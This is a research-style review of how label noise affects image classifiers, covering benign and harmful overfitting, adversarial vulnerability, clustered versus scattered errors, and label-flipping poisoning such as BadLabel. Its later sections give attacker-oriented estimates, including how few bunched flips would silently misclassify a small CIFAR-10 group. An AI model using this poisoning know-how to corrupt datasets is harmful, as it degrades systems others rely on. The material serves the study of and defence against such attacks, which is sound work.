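### Where fitting the noise costs accuracy

Benign overfitting requires the weak directions to far outnumber the examples. Their total variance must also be small compared with the number of examples, or the model will learn the true signal too weakly. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) argues that we should not generally expect benign overfitting even in linear regression, because it usually fails when the true relationship is not linear.

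*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) studies functions of a fixed number of variables that fit all the noisy labels and are nearly as smooth as possible while doing so. For a certain range of smoothness measures, it proves that the error of any such function stays above the best possible error by at least a constant, however much data there is. A smooth function has to bend gradually to reach a wrong label, so it is also wrong in a neighbourhood whose width is comparable to the distance to the next training point. More data make these neighbourhoods smaller but more numerous, so together they still cover a fixed share of the space.

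Karhadkar and colleagues also describe how overfitting is commonly classified: it is benign if the extra error vanishes, catastrophic if the error becomes as bad as possible, and tempered if it lies in between, as with the nearest neighbour rule. They cite a proof that two-layer networks trained on flipped labels overfit benignly when the number of dimensions is at least about *n*² log *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, but that the overfitting is tempered in one dimension. For 50,000 examples, *n*² log *n* is about 27 billion, far more than the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture.

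In practice, memorising wrong labels lowers the test accuracy of some image networks but not others. The MNIST perceptrons of Baygorrea and Gomes showed tempered overfitting at best, while the larger convolutional networks of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová lost no accuracy. An engineer testing on correctly labelled pictures would notice only the first outcome.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, usually by too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The attacker can usually change every pixel, but only by up to a fixed amount. A classifier's adversarial error is the share of new inputs for which some permitted alteration produces a wrong answer. It is never lower than the ordinary test error and can be much higher. The critical sample ratio is similar, but it counts inputs whose predicted class can be changed this way, whether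 or not the original prediction was right.

A classifier could be wrong only at the exact positions of the mislabelled training points and still have zero test error, because a new picture almost never coincides with a training picture. But an attacker could move any nearby picture onto one of those positions. Belkin and colleagues proved something similar for their own methods. As the training set grows, the classifier is wrong on only a tiny share of the space, but every point has some of these errors close to it. A directed search could find them even though random changes to an input rarely would.

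Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, tested whether this happens in neural networks. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to the pixels of two MNIST pictures, one of a "0" and one of a "1". They then flipped a share of the labels and trained a four-layer network until it fitted all of them, where it could. They attacked the network with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly alters the pixels in the direction that raises the loss while keeping the total change within the limit.

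When the pixel noise was weak, the examples of each digit were almost identical, so the network could not memorise the flipped labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. With stronger noise, the network could tell the examples apart and fitted every label. At one noise strength, test error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates while adversarial error rose considerably. The attacker could change each pixel by a quarter of its full range, which is easily visible, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but is not a realistic attack.

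In the last layer's representation of the pictures, most adversarial examples lay close to training examples whose wrong label matched the class the attack had produced. There were far fewer adversarial examples at training step 20, before the network had fitted the flipped labels, than at step 160, when it had fitted them all. Early stopping may therefore protect a network against adversarial examples as well as preserve its accuracy.

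On the full MNIST dataset, with random labels on some of the digits, adversarial error again rose much faster than test error. Similar tests on CIFAR-10 used a 121-layer network called DenseNet. With 10% label noise, roughly 80% of test pictures were vulnerable to an attacker who could change each pixel by 0.004 of its range, about one brightness level out of 255. With 70% label noise, a change of 0.001 was enough to make roughly the same share vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal (2022) read these figures from the plot in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*. Heavy label noise also lowers ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, so at 70% noise the network would have misclassified some of the vulnerable pictures without any attack.

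Memorised labels are not the only cause of adversarial vulnerability, since networks trained on clean labels are also easy to fool. Sanyal and colleagues reduced adversarial error on CIFAR-100 without correcting any labels. They trained on its fine classes and then combined the scores into scores for broader classes, which seems to make the network learn more detailed features. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) infers that memorisation is not a cause, because earlier work traces the vulnerability to features that predict the class but are easy to alter. That inference is weak, since the survey also reports finding no relevant studies, although the experiments above had appeared four years earlier.

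### Robust training and rare examples

Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, makes networks less likely to memorise wrong labels. They gave random labels to 15% of the 60,000 MNIST training digits. An ordinary network fitted the whole set, while an adversarially trained one got 997 examples wrong, 994 of which had random labels. But about 8,100 of the 9,000 randomly labelled digits would have wrong labels if the draw included all ten classes, so the adversarially trained network apparently still memorised around 7,000 wrong labels.

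Adversarial training also makes the network less accurate on ordinary pictures, as the CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-50 show.

| | No alterations in training | Alterations of size 0.25 | Alterations of size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 95.25% | 92.77% | 81.62% |
| Training accuracy | 99.98% | 97.23% | 86.03% |

The sizes here measure the length of the whole alteration, not the change to each pixel. Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of the loss to rare examples with correct labels. During training, a network cannot distinguish an unusual cat that resembles no other cat in the training set from a dog mislabelled "cat", and robust training tends to fit neither. But similar unusual cats can appear in the test set. Sanyal and colleagues found pairs of nearly identical training and test pictures that an ordinary network got right and a robust one got wrong. They also found that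 an ordinary network's success on the training pictures that robust networks missed depended more than average on having trained on those pictures, as we would expect if they are rare.

### The covering argument

A small fraction of wrong labels can put one near almost every picture. Suppose 5% of 50,000 training examples, chosen at random, have wrong labels, and consider a ball around a picture that contains 0.1% of the data. We expect the ball to hold 50 training examples, of which 2.5 are mislabelled. The probability that none is mislabelled is (1 − 0.001 × 0.05)^50,000, which is about e^(−2.5), or 8%, so the ball contains at least one wrong label with probability about 92%.

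| Wrong labels | Expected number in the ball | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 2% | 1 | 63% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 10% | 5 | 99.3% |

If 1,000 such balls divide up all the data, and each contains only one true class, then about 92% of new pictures share a ball with a mislabelled training picture. A classifier that has fitted every label gives that training picture the wrong class. An attacker who can move a picture by up to the width of a ball can therefore make the classifier get about 92% of new pictures wrong, even if its test accuracy is perfect.

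Sanyal and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for data that fall into balls with one class each. Paleka and Sanyal removed that condition. They use the covering number *N*, which is the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover a region *C* of the input space. Let μ be the share of the data in that region and η the share of wrong labels, with two classes. If the number of training examples is at least

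(8*N* / μη) log(2*N*/δ),

then with probability 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least μ/4 against alterations of size ρ.

The factor of a quarter comes from two halvings. First, we consider only the class that has at least half of the data in the region. Second, we discard every ball that holds less than half the average amount of that class, because such balls may contain no mislabelled examples. The discarded balls together hold at most half of the class's data in the region, so the remaining balls hold at least a quarter of the region's data. With enough training examples, each remaining ball very probably contains a mislabelled example of the class. Any two points in a ball of radius ρ/2 are at most ρ apart, so the attacker can move any point in the ball to the mislabelled example.

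For *N* = 1,000, μ = 1, η = 5% and δ = 5%, the theorem requires about 1.7 million examples. This is far more than in the calculation above, because the theorem also covers very unequal balls.

Real image datasets are far too small to meet this requirement. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that covering the whole space of MNIST-sized pictures at ρ = 0.2 would take about 10⁷⁸⁴ training examples, yet networks trained on MNIST's tens of thousands of digits are already vulnerable. They also show that the theorem can't be improved much without further assumptions, because random points on a high-dimensional sphere lie so far apart that a classifier can fit exponentially many noisy labels and still resist small changes to almost any input. The covering argument therefore explains vulnerability only where the data are dense, and CIFAR-10 pictures are unlikely to be dense enough at the tiny distances that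 attacks use.

One proposed explanation for the harm is that networks spread each memorised error further than they need to. In a constructed example, all the data lie along a line in a plane. One type of classifier fits a wrong label by changing its answer on a tiny stretch of the line. Another type changes its answer in a T-shaped region, with a narrow stem touching the line at the mislabelled point and a wide bar just above the line. Both have good test accuracy because test points lie on the line. With the second type, however, an attacker can change the predicted class of any point under the bar by pushing it slightly upwards. Some experimental evidence suggests that networks behave like the second type, but for real networks this is an unproved conjecture.

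### Random, chosen and human errors

Paleka and Sanyal also compare random flips with worst-case poisoning, in which an attacker places mislabelled points to make the adversarial error as high as possible. Random flips cause at least half as much adversarial error as worst-case poisoning if the attacker who later alters the inputs can move them twice as far, and if the training set, and so the number of flips, is larger by a logarithmic factor.

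The logarithm comes from random flips landing in balls that already have a wrong label. A poisoner can put one wrong label in each of the 1,000 balls with 1,000 flips, but random flips take about 7,500 on average to hit them all. Doubling the distance makes up for the random flips not landing at the centre of each ball.

This result covers only attacks that aim to make as many inputs as possible vulnerable to small alterations. Random noise already suits that aim because it spreads errors out. The result does not cover an attacker who wants the classifier to reproduce a wrong label on a whole class of unaltered pictures.

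Memorising human labelling errors did less damage than memorising random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained 34-layer ResNets to fit every label in the human-labelled versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where about 9% and 40% of labels are wrong, and compared them with networks trained on uniform label noise at the same rates. The networks trained on uniform noise were easier to fool on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

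The likely reason is that people mislabel unusual pictures. The mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures had higher memorisation scores than average, which means that a network's performance on them depends heavily on having trained on them. An unusual picture resembles few test pictures, so a wrong label on it can cause fewer errors than a wrong label on a typical truck. An attacker who wants to cause this kind of harm would therefore flip the labels of typical pictures.

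### Linear models that become fragile, and some that do not

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied the same kind of linear regression as Bartlett and colleagues. Unless the noise is too small, the ordinary error goes to zero as the training set grows, while the adversarial error grows without limit, even when the true relationship is hard to attack.

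The earlier case with 1,000 examples shows why. To fit an error of 1, the model adds a tenth of that example's weak features to its weights, and this addition has a squared length of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The thousand additions are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths sum to about 100, and the noise alone gives the weights a length of about 10. Moving an input by a distance *a* can change the output by up to *a* times the length of the weights. Moving a typical input, which has length 4.5, by only 0.1 in the worst direction therefore changes the output by about 1. Without an attack, the typical error from fitting the noise is about 0.14.

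Without noise in the labels, the fitted weight vector is never longer than the true one, so fitting the training data exactly does not create this weakness to attacks. Penalising the length of the weight vector helps against attacks but makes ordinary predictions worse. Hao and Zhang prove that, under further conditions, no strength of penalty makes both the error under attack and the ordinary error small. They extend the main result to very wide two-layer networks that behave like linear models during training.

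*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) extends the argument to every method that fits noisy numerical labels exactly. In one simulation, Peng and Yang fitted a curve to 80 noisy points between −2 and 2. A standard smoothing method had a median error of 0.072, which rose to 0.158 when an attacker could move the input by 0.05. A similar method that passed through every point had an error of 0.093 without the attack and 0.827 with it. This attacker can reach about two training points from a typical input, and the fitted curve has a spike at each one. More training data make the attack more damaging, because the spikes get closer together.

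They conclude that deep networks that fit noisy data exactly cannot achieve the best possible robustness. In their theory, though, the damage depends on how many training points lie within the attacker's reach. If 3,072-dimensional images fill the space evenly, practically no training points are within reach of a small alteration, so the theory has the same difficulty with real images as the covering argument.

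Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) give a more hopeful result in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*. They adversarially train a linear classifier on two classes, where each example is its class centre plus random variation and some labels are wrong. The classifier fits the wrong labels and still gets close to the lowest possible error, both with and without an attack. The result requires a low share of wrong labels, moderate changes to the inputs by the attacker, and at least about *n*² log *n* dimensions, where *n* is the number of training examples.

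The two results are compatible because their data differ. In Chen and colleagues' model, every feature varies substantially, so small weights are enough to fit each wrong label. The class centres must also move apart as the dimension grows, while the distance the attacker can move an input stays fixed. A classifier only needs the right sign, so fitting the noise can weaken the true signal without causing errors, as long as the signal still decides the sign.

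Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a simplified vision transformer in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*. The noise in their model is in irrelevant patches of the picture, and all the labels are correct. Their theorem therefore shows that a transformer can fit its training data exactly and remain robust, but it doesn't cover transformers that have memorised wrong labels.

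## Why does it matter where the wrong labels fall?

Wrong labels can also make a network misclassify unaltered pictures, and whether they do depends as much on where they fall as on how many there are. If they are scattered over a class, correct labels on similar pictures usually outnumber them, so the network still learns the right label. If the same number fall on one group of similar pictures, they outnumber the correct labels there, and the network learns the wrong label for that group.

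### The network as a vote among neighbours

In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a formula. They started from a nearest-neighbours classifier, which finds the *m* training examples closest to a new input and returns their most common label. They proposed that a convolutional network does roughly the same thing, with closeness measured in the network's own features.

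Their main evidence is the probabilities that networks output after training on noisy labels. If uniform noise redraws 30% of the CIFAR-10 labels, about 73% of the labels among a typical truck's neighbours are "truck" and about 3% are each of the other classes. The network's probabilities on test pictures were close to these shares. When the noise moved labels from each class to a single rival class, the network split its probability between the true class and the rival.

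They also directly compared the probabilities a network gave for a picture with the labels of that picture's nearest neighbours, and found them similar. This is weaker evidence because they chose the number of neighbours separately for each picture, between 10 and 300, to give the best match. They also ran the comparison on a network trained on clean labels.

The formula gives the probability that the true class wins the vote. Let γ be the share of labels that the noise process redraws. Let *C*(*k*) be the share of the neighbours that truly belong to class *k*, and let *P*(*j*|*k*) be the probability that a redrawn label on class *k* becomes *j*. A neighbour then has label *j* with probability

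*qⱼ* = (1 − γ) *C*(*j*) + γ [*P*(*j*|1) *C*(1) + … + *P*(*j*|*K*) *C*(*K*)].

The first term covers labels that the process leaves alone, and the second covers labels that it redraws. If the neighbours' labels are independent, the probability that the true class *t* wins is

*Q* = Σ [*m*! / (*n*₁! … *n_K*!)] *q*₁^*n*₁ … *q_K*^*n_K*.

The sum runs over all the ways to divide *m* labels among the classes (*n*₁ for the first class, and so on) in which *nₜ* is larger than every other count.

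Suppose that all the neighbours are trucks and that γ is 0.4. If every redrawn label becomes "automobile", the two labels have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If the new labels are uniform over the ten classes, "truck" has probability 0.64 and each other class has 0.04. The formula then gives these probabilities that "truck" wins:

| Neighbours that vote | All redrawn labels become "automobile" | Redrawn labels are uniform |
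|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 64% |
| 5 | 68% | 88% |
| 25 | 85% | over 99.9% |

A larger vote helps as long as the true class is the most common label. If more than half of the trucks are labelled as automobiles, then a larger vote makes the wrong answer more certain.

### The same number of errors, scattered or bunched

Drory and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with increasing levels of label noise. They stopped training early, because a network that memorised the wrong labels might become less resistant to them. When the wrong labels were spread evenly across the classes, accuracy fell noticeably only as the noise level approached 90%. When all the mislabelled examples of a class were given the same wrong label, accuracy fell near 50%.

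They then bunched the wrong labels together. They trained a network on clean labels and used its last hidden layer to divide the training pictures in each class into clusters of similar pictures. They chose one cluster per class and gave every picture in it the same wrong label. This made about 10% of the labels wrong with ten clusters per class, and about 50% with two.

With 20% of MNIST labels wrong, a network reached nearly 100% accuracy when the errors were scattered and about 80% when they were bunched. Bunched errors can win the vote among a test digit's neighbours, because almost every test digit has neighbours that all lie inside a relabelled cluster or all lie outside one. The network therefore gets about the same share of test digits wrong as the share of training digits that were relabelled, so even a little bunched noise lowers accuracy. Drory and colleagues give the example of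 an annotator who labels every poodle as a cat. The annotator may get most dogs right, but the network will still learn that poodles are cats.

The formula matched actual nearest-neighbours classifiers very well. It matched convolutional networks less closely, and Drory and colleagues call it a first-order approximation for them. The theory gives a different accuracy curve for each neighbourhood size but doesn't determine which size applies to a given network, so they compared each network with a family of curves. In most cases the network's curve was close to the family for its own type of noise and clearly different from the others. The theory is therefore better at predicting the noise level at which accuracy collapses than at predicting accuracy to within a few points. It would also be hard for an engineer to use, because estimating *C* for a network required the outputs of another network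 trained on clean labels.

### Interpolating networks reproduce the noise

A network trained until it fits every label can repeat the labelling errors on test images. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) describe a CIFAR-10 training set in which 30% of the dogs are mislabelled as cats. Most of the dogs are still labelled "dog", so a vote over the labels of many similar training images would classify nearly all test dogs correctly. But a ResNet that fits every training label classifies roughly 30% of test dogs as cats, and the other classes are unaffected.

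The effect occurs even when the training labels don't identify the affected class. In another experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal labelled every CIFAR-10 picture only as "animal" or "object", then relabelled 30% of the cats as objects, which made 3% of all labels wrong. The trained network classified roughly 30% of test cats as objects and mostly got the other animals right.

They also varied the share of one class that they relabelled as another, from 0% to 100%. The network's error rate on that class rose roughly in line with the share of wrong labels. The best possible classifier would ignore the wrong labels up to 50% and, above that, always predict the wrong label for that class.

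Nakkiran and Bansal propose a general rule, the feature calibration conjecture, about ways of dividing inputs into groups, such as the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They call a division a *distinguishable feature* with error ε if the same kind of network, trained on the same number of examples to predict an input's group, could do so on new inputs with an error of at most ε. For such a feature, they conjecture that an interpolating network gives each label to each group about as often as that label appears in that group in the training data. More exactly, they conjecture that if we record only an input's group and its label, the distribution of the network's answers on new inputs differs from the distribution in the data by at most ε in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

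This bound is weaker than the experiments suggest, because ε applies to all the inputs together. The mislabelled 30% of dogs make up 3% of CIFAR-10. If the network can identify the ten classes with 5% error, the conjecture allows dogs classified as cats to make up anywhere from 0% to 8% of the test pictures. For smaller groups, the conjecture hardly constrains the result.

Nakkiran and Bansal prove the conjecture for the nearest neighbour rule, which gives each test input the label of its nearest training example. If the rule can identify the groups with error ε, a random test input and its nearest training example belong to the same group in all but a share ε of cases. If that training example is also distributed almost like a random input, the rule's answers within each group have almost the same label frequencies as the training data, including the wrong labels. They list a proof for other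 models as an open problem.

Two of their other tests did not show the pattern, but neither contradicts the conjecture. A multilayer perceptron trained on the animal and object labels did not single out the cats, but such a network cannot tell cats from dogs well enough for the ten classes to count as a distinguishable feature. An early-stopped ResNet did not reproduce the errors either, but it had not fitted the wrong labels, and the conjecture covers only interpolating classifiers.

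The conjecture fails for ensembles, which combine the answers of several classifiers, even when each classifier interpolates. Nakkiran and Bansal think this is because the combined vote favours the most common label, so the ensemble behaves more like the best possible classifier. The conjecture fails in the same way for nearest-neighbours classifiers that use many neighbours.

Nakkiran and Bansal also acknowledge that the conjecture covers "natural" data without a definition of what is natural.

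The two accounts fit together if longer training has a similar effect to shrinking the neighbourhood. Nakkiran and Bansal trained a network on CIFAR-10 with labels corrupted by a random pattern of class swaps. As training went on, the network reproduced more of the swaps on its training pictures, and the increase on test pictures was almost exactly the same. Stopping early or averaging several networks can therefore protect a network from scattered errors, but neither method helps with bunched errors. If every poodle in the training set is labelled "cat", a vote among a new poodle's nearest neighbours returns "cat" whether it counts one neighbour or a hundred.

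### Which labels move the decision boundary

Oyen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that networks vote. They consider the best classifier that anyone could build from unlimited noisy data. Let *pᵢ*(*x*) be the probability that input *x* truly belongs to class *i*, and let ηᵢₖ(*x*) be the probability that an input of class *i* at *x* gets the label *k*. The probability of seeing label *k* at *x* is then

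*qₖ*(*x*) = η₁ₖ(*x*) *p*₁(*x*) + … + η_*Kₖ*(*x*) *p_K*(*x*),

and the classifier returns the class with the largest *q*. Under uniform and class-conditional noise, η is the same for every input. If η can vary with *x*, the noise can concentrate where it does most damage. The most damaging wrong label at any input is the runner-up, the class that was already second most likely there. Oyen and colleagues conclude that tests with noise that ignores the input give an optimistic picture of how robust a classifier is.

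A small calculation, not in their paper, shows how many flips are needed to change the classifier's answer. Suppose pictures of a certain kind are trucks with probability *a* and automobiles with probability *b*, where *a* is larger. If someone changes a share *u* of all the labels on these pictures from "truck" to "automobile", the classifier's answer switches to "automobile" when *a* − *u* < *b* + *u*, or *u* > (*a* − *b*)/2.

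- For blurred pictures with *a* = 0.55 and *b* = 0.45, moving just over 5% of the labels is enough. Accuracy on these pictures falls from 55% to 45%.
- For clear pictures with *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.01, it takes just over 49% of the labels. Accuracy falls from 99% to 1%.

Even a small amount of label noise near a decision boundary matters, because a few flips are enough to move the boundary. In both cases, though, the classifier loses about two points of accuracy for each percentage point of labels changed.

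Oyen and colleagues argue that the worst noise falls on the clearest examples, far from the true boundary, where it creates a new boundary inside a class. The calculation supports this for a noise process that relabels nearly everything in a region, but not for someone who flips only as many labels as necessary. Changing every "truck" label to "automobile" relabels 55% of the blurred pictures and lowers accuracy on them by 10 points, whereas it relabels 99% of the clear ones and lowers accuracy on them by 98 points.

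They tested this on artificial data with two features and ten classes. When the examples furthest from a boundary were the most likely to be flipped, and always to the second most likely class, a small network lost significant accuracy with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong. In a second test, every example had the same chance of a flip, and only the choice of wrong label depended on the input. The loss of accuracy was then statistically indistinguishable from the loss under class-conditional noise. So which examples were relabelled mattered more than which wrong label they were given. The difference between the types of noise seemed to shrink in data with five features and more classes.

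The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10. Oyen and colleagues chose which labels to flip by how similar each picture looked to the average of other classes, and tested four methods designed to cope with noisy labels. At 20% noise, each method's accuracy was within two points of its accuracy when flips depended only on a picture's class. At 40%, with errors split between two wrong classes, all four methods did worse on the picture-dependent flips. MixUp, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels, reached 78.3% accuracy on these flips, compared with 86.3% on the class-dependent ones.

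The order reversed when 60% of labels were wrong and each class was confused with only one other. MixUp scored 12.3% on class-conditional flips and 41.8% on picture-dependent ones, and the other three methods also did better on picture-dependent flips. The local vote predicts this reversal, because evenly spread flips do little harm below 50% and overturn a whole class above it, whereas uneven flips overturn some regions early and leave others intact.

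### How people's mistakes bunch together

Honest labelling errors are partly bunched, because people tend to misread the same kinds of picture. Wei and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy using CIFAR-10N, a set of human labels they collected. They trained a 34-layer ResNet on the human labels, and on artificial labels with the same average transition matrix but with errors scattered at random within each class. The last column is the accuracy with human labels plus the accuracy gap they report.

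| Training labels | Share wrong | Test accuracy, human errors | Test accuracy, scattered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 | – | 92.9% | – |
| Majority of three workers | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| Wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

The errors that remained after the majority vote lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The same number of scattered errors, with the same confusions between classes, lowered it by less than 1 point. The confusions between classes therefore do not fully explain the drop in accuracy.

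Better training methods mostly removed the gap. With DivideMix it was less than half a point in every set, and early-learning regularisation did slightly better on the human errors than on the scattered ones. On CIFAR-100 the gap was only 1.2 points for standard training, and for several methods it was reversed. Human errors cluster enough to hurt ordinary training, but apparently not so tightly that wrong labels outnumber correct ones in most neighbourhoods.

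This is compatible with Paleka and Sanyal's finding that networks trained on human errors are harder to fool with small alterations than networks trained on uniform noise. To illustrate the effect of errors on unusual pictures, they use an example with half the data in a few dense groups and half in many sparse ones. If the noise affects all groups alike, every classifier that fits the labels is vulnerable on a substantial share of inputs. If it affects only the sparse groups, some classifier can fit every label and remain robust on almost all inputs.

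Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, artificially create label errors that depend on the picture. They blur, fog or otherwise degrade CIFAR-10 pictures, show them to four different classifiers, and use one randomly chosen classifier's answer as the label. Many of the wrong labels fall in the same class. Severe pixel noise pushes labels towards "frog", and blur often pushes them towards "cat".

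At noise rates of about 10% and 20%, training on these labels gave about the same accuracy as training on an older benchmark in which imperfect classifiers label undamaged pictures. Islam and colleagues report that Co-teaching and DivideMix can fail on their labels in ways that do not appear on the older benchmark at a similar noise rate, and they attribute this to the direction of the errors. The DivideMix result is hard to interpret, though, because the method reached only about 70% accuracy even at 10% noise, compared with roughly 85% for standard training. Wei and colleagues got 95% from DivideMix on human labels with a similar error rate, so Islam and colleagues' set-up may not have suited it.

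### Counting the flips on CIFAR-10

Suppose that a network labels each picture by local vote, returning the most common label among similar pictures. Suppose also that it would classify everything correctly if trained on clean labels, and that only the labels the attacker flips are wrong. The number of labels the attacker has to flip then depends on the target.

| Target | Flips needed | Share of the 50,000 labels | Loss of average test accuracy |
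|---|---|---|---|
| All ten classes, with uniform noise | 45,000 | 90% | 90 points |
| All ten classes, each sent to its own rival | 25,010 | 50% | 100 points |
| One class, sent to a single rival | 2,501 | 5% | 10 points |
| A distinct group of 100 pictures, sent to a single rival | 51 | 0.1% | 0.2 points |

The first row is the (*K* − 1)/*K* threshold, at which uniform noise removes the signal and the network can only guess. In the third row, 2,501 of the 5,000 trucks are relabelled "automobile", outnumbering the 2,499 still labelled "truck". The last row applies the same majority rule to a group of similar pictures, such as one unusual model of truck, where 51 wrong labels outnumber 49 correct ones.

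In each of the last three rows, accuracy falls by about two points for each percentage point of labels flipped. Bunching the flips therefore lets an attacker who can change only a few labels control the network's answers on one small group, but it does little damage to average accuracy. If the test set has the same mix of pictures as the training set, the group makes up 20 of the 10,000 test pictures, which accounts for the 0.2-point drop. When Wei and colleagues trained the same network five times on clean CIFAR-10 labels, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.11 points, so an engineer who saw a drop of 0.2 points would have little reason to suspect an attack.

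If an interpolating network reproduces the training labels in proportion, the 51 flips will make it misclassify only about half of the group. The attacker would then need to flip all 100 labels to be sure that the whole group is misclassified, which is still just 0.2% of the training labels.

The group must be distinct enough for the network to separate it from other trucks, and 100 pictures may be too few for it to learn the difference. If the attacker instead flips 51 trucks scattered through the class, they make up 1% of the trucks and correct labels outnumber them everywhere. The figure of 51 is an extrapolation, because the smallest CIFAR-10 clusters that Drory and colleagues relabelled held about 500 pictures, and Nakkiran and Bansal's CIFAR-10 tests mislabelled parts of whole classes.

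Errors already in the data reduce the number of flips an attacker needs. Wei and colleagues found that workers confused trucks and automobiles much more often than other classes, at a rate of about 25% to 30%. If 1,250 of the 5,000 trucks already have the label "automobile", 3,750 correct labels remain, and the attacker needs only 1,251 flips instead of 2,501 to make "automobile" the majority label for trucks. These counts assume that the attacker simply relabels pictures from the target group. An attacker who uses optimisation to find the most damaging flips may need fewer.

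## What can an attacker who chooses the flips do that chance does not?

An attacker who selects flips by optimisation can make a network learn the wrong labels before the right ones. They can also plant a backdoor that responds to a pattern found in none of the training pictures. The same number of random flips does neither under ordinary training. Older label-flipping attacks, which go back at least to 2010, mostly targeted spam filters and other simple models that choose between two classes. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *BadLabel*, extended them to deep networks with many classes. (This is not the group behind the random-label experiments of 2016.)

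### Flipping the clearest pictures

BadLabel aims to find the flips that would give trained classifiers the highest loss for a given flip budget. The attacker doesn't know which classifier the victim will train, so they train a surrogate on the correct labels to stand in for it. Throughout training, they record the probability that the surrogate gives each class for each picture, because the surrogate at different epochs can represent the many classifiers a victim might end up with. The attacker then relabels the pictures with the lowest recorded probabilities, giving each one its least probable class.

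Suppose the surrogate assigns a probability of one in a million to "deer" for a clear side view of a truck, and at least 1% to every class for a blurred truck. Labelling the clear truck "deer" then gives a loss of 13.8, while a wrong label on the blurred truck gives at most 4.6, so the attacker flips the clear truck first. Honest labellers, by contrast, mostly mislabel unusual pictures.

This rule places the errors far from the boundaries between classes. In an artificial example with three classes, Zhang, Song and colleagues show that the errors also form clusters. This is probably because easily classified examples tend to resemble one another. The researchers do not map the clusters on CIFAR-10, but they show that the losses of right and wrong labels overlap much more under BadLabel than under ordinary noise.

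### Why networks learn these labels first

When 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were BadLabel flips, the wrong labels tended to have lower losses than the right ones after five epochs, the reverse of the usual early-learning pattern. By the tenth epoch, the losses of the two groups were nearly indistinguishable.

Theory for noisy labels usually predicts that networks learn correct labels before wrong ones. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a two-layer convolutional network fits all the correctly labelled examples before it memorises the others. In its model, each example combines a signal that depends on its class with noise that does not. The network learns the signal from the correctly labelled examples, and it can fit a wrong label only through that example's own noise. This argument does not apply to BadLabel, because its wrong labels fall on groups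 of similar pictures, so the network can learn them as a shared pattern.

The linear model of early learning, in which errors shared by many similar examples shrink fastest, also suggests why the network learns these labels before the correct ones. Suppose 100 clear trucks are all relabelled "deer" and any two of them have a similarity of 0.9, while another 100 unusual trucks keep their correct labels and any two have a similarity of 0.3. Each picture has a similarity of 1 with itself, and we ignore similarities between the two groups. The error shared by a whole group shrinks at a rate proportional to λ, which is 1 + 99 × 0.9 = 90.1 for the clear trucks and 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7 for the unusual ones. The model therefore learns the wrong labels about three times as fast, because the attacker put them on the pictures that the network would have learned first anyway.

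The BadLabel paper does not include this calculation and relies on plots of the losses. It also does not count how many wrong labels the network reproduces at each epoch, so the evidence for the reversal is less detailed than the evidence for ordinary early learning. Liu and Lu also saw a reversal with random errors, but in full-batch training, whereas BadLabel reverses the order in ordinary small-batch training.

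### What BadLabel does to accuracy

Zhang, Song and colleagues tested standard training and 11 methods for coping with noisy labels, using an 18-layer ResNet. The table gives the best CIFAR-10 test accuracy at any epoch. This overstates how well every method would do in practice, because an engineer without correct labels could not tell which epoch was best.

| Method | 20% wrong, uniform noise | 20% wrong, BadLabel | 60% wrong, uniform noise | 60% wrong, BadLabel |
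|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.21% | 76.76% | 69.79% | 39.64% |
| Early-learning regularisation | 92.85% | 85.73% | 87.99% | 35.24% |
| DivideMix | 96.21% | 84.81% | 94.80% | 28.38% |
| ProMix | 97.40% | 94.95% | 90.80% | 24.87% |
| Robust DivideMix | 95.45% | 92.07% | 94.25% | 76.47% |

When 20% of the labels are flipped, BadLabel lowers the accuracy of standard training by only about 8 points more than uniform noise does, and ProMix, a more recent method that selects labels that are probably correct, loses less than 3 points. At 60%, the gap between BadLabel and uniform noise is 30 points for standard training and 66 points for DivideMix.

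DivideMix does worse than standard training at 60% noise because it relies on the small-loss rule, which treats low-loss labels as correct. Under BadLabel, many low-loss labels are wrong, so the method trains on them and throws away correct ones. Early-learning regularisation has a similar weakness because it holds the network to its early predictions, which are often wrong here. At 80% noise, DivideMix reached only 6.87% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, because the network had systematically learned the wrong classes.

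When BadLabel flipped 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the labels, the best accuracies under standard training were 76.8%, 58.8%, 39.6% and 17.8%. Each was within about 3 points of the share of labels still correct, as in the MNIST tests where Drory and colleagues relabelled whole clusters. Flipping just over half the labels in each group could do up to twice as much damage per flip, so an attacker could probably do more damage than BadLabel does.

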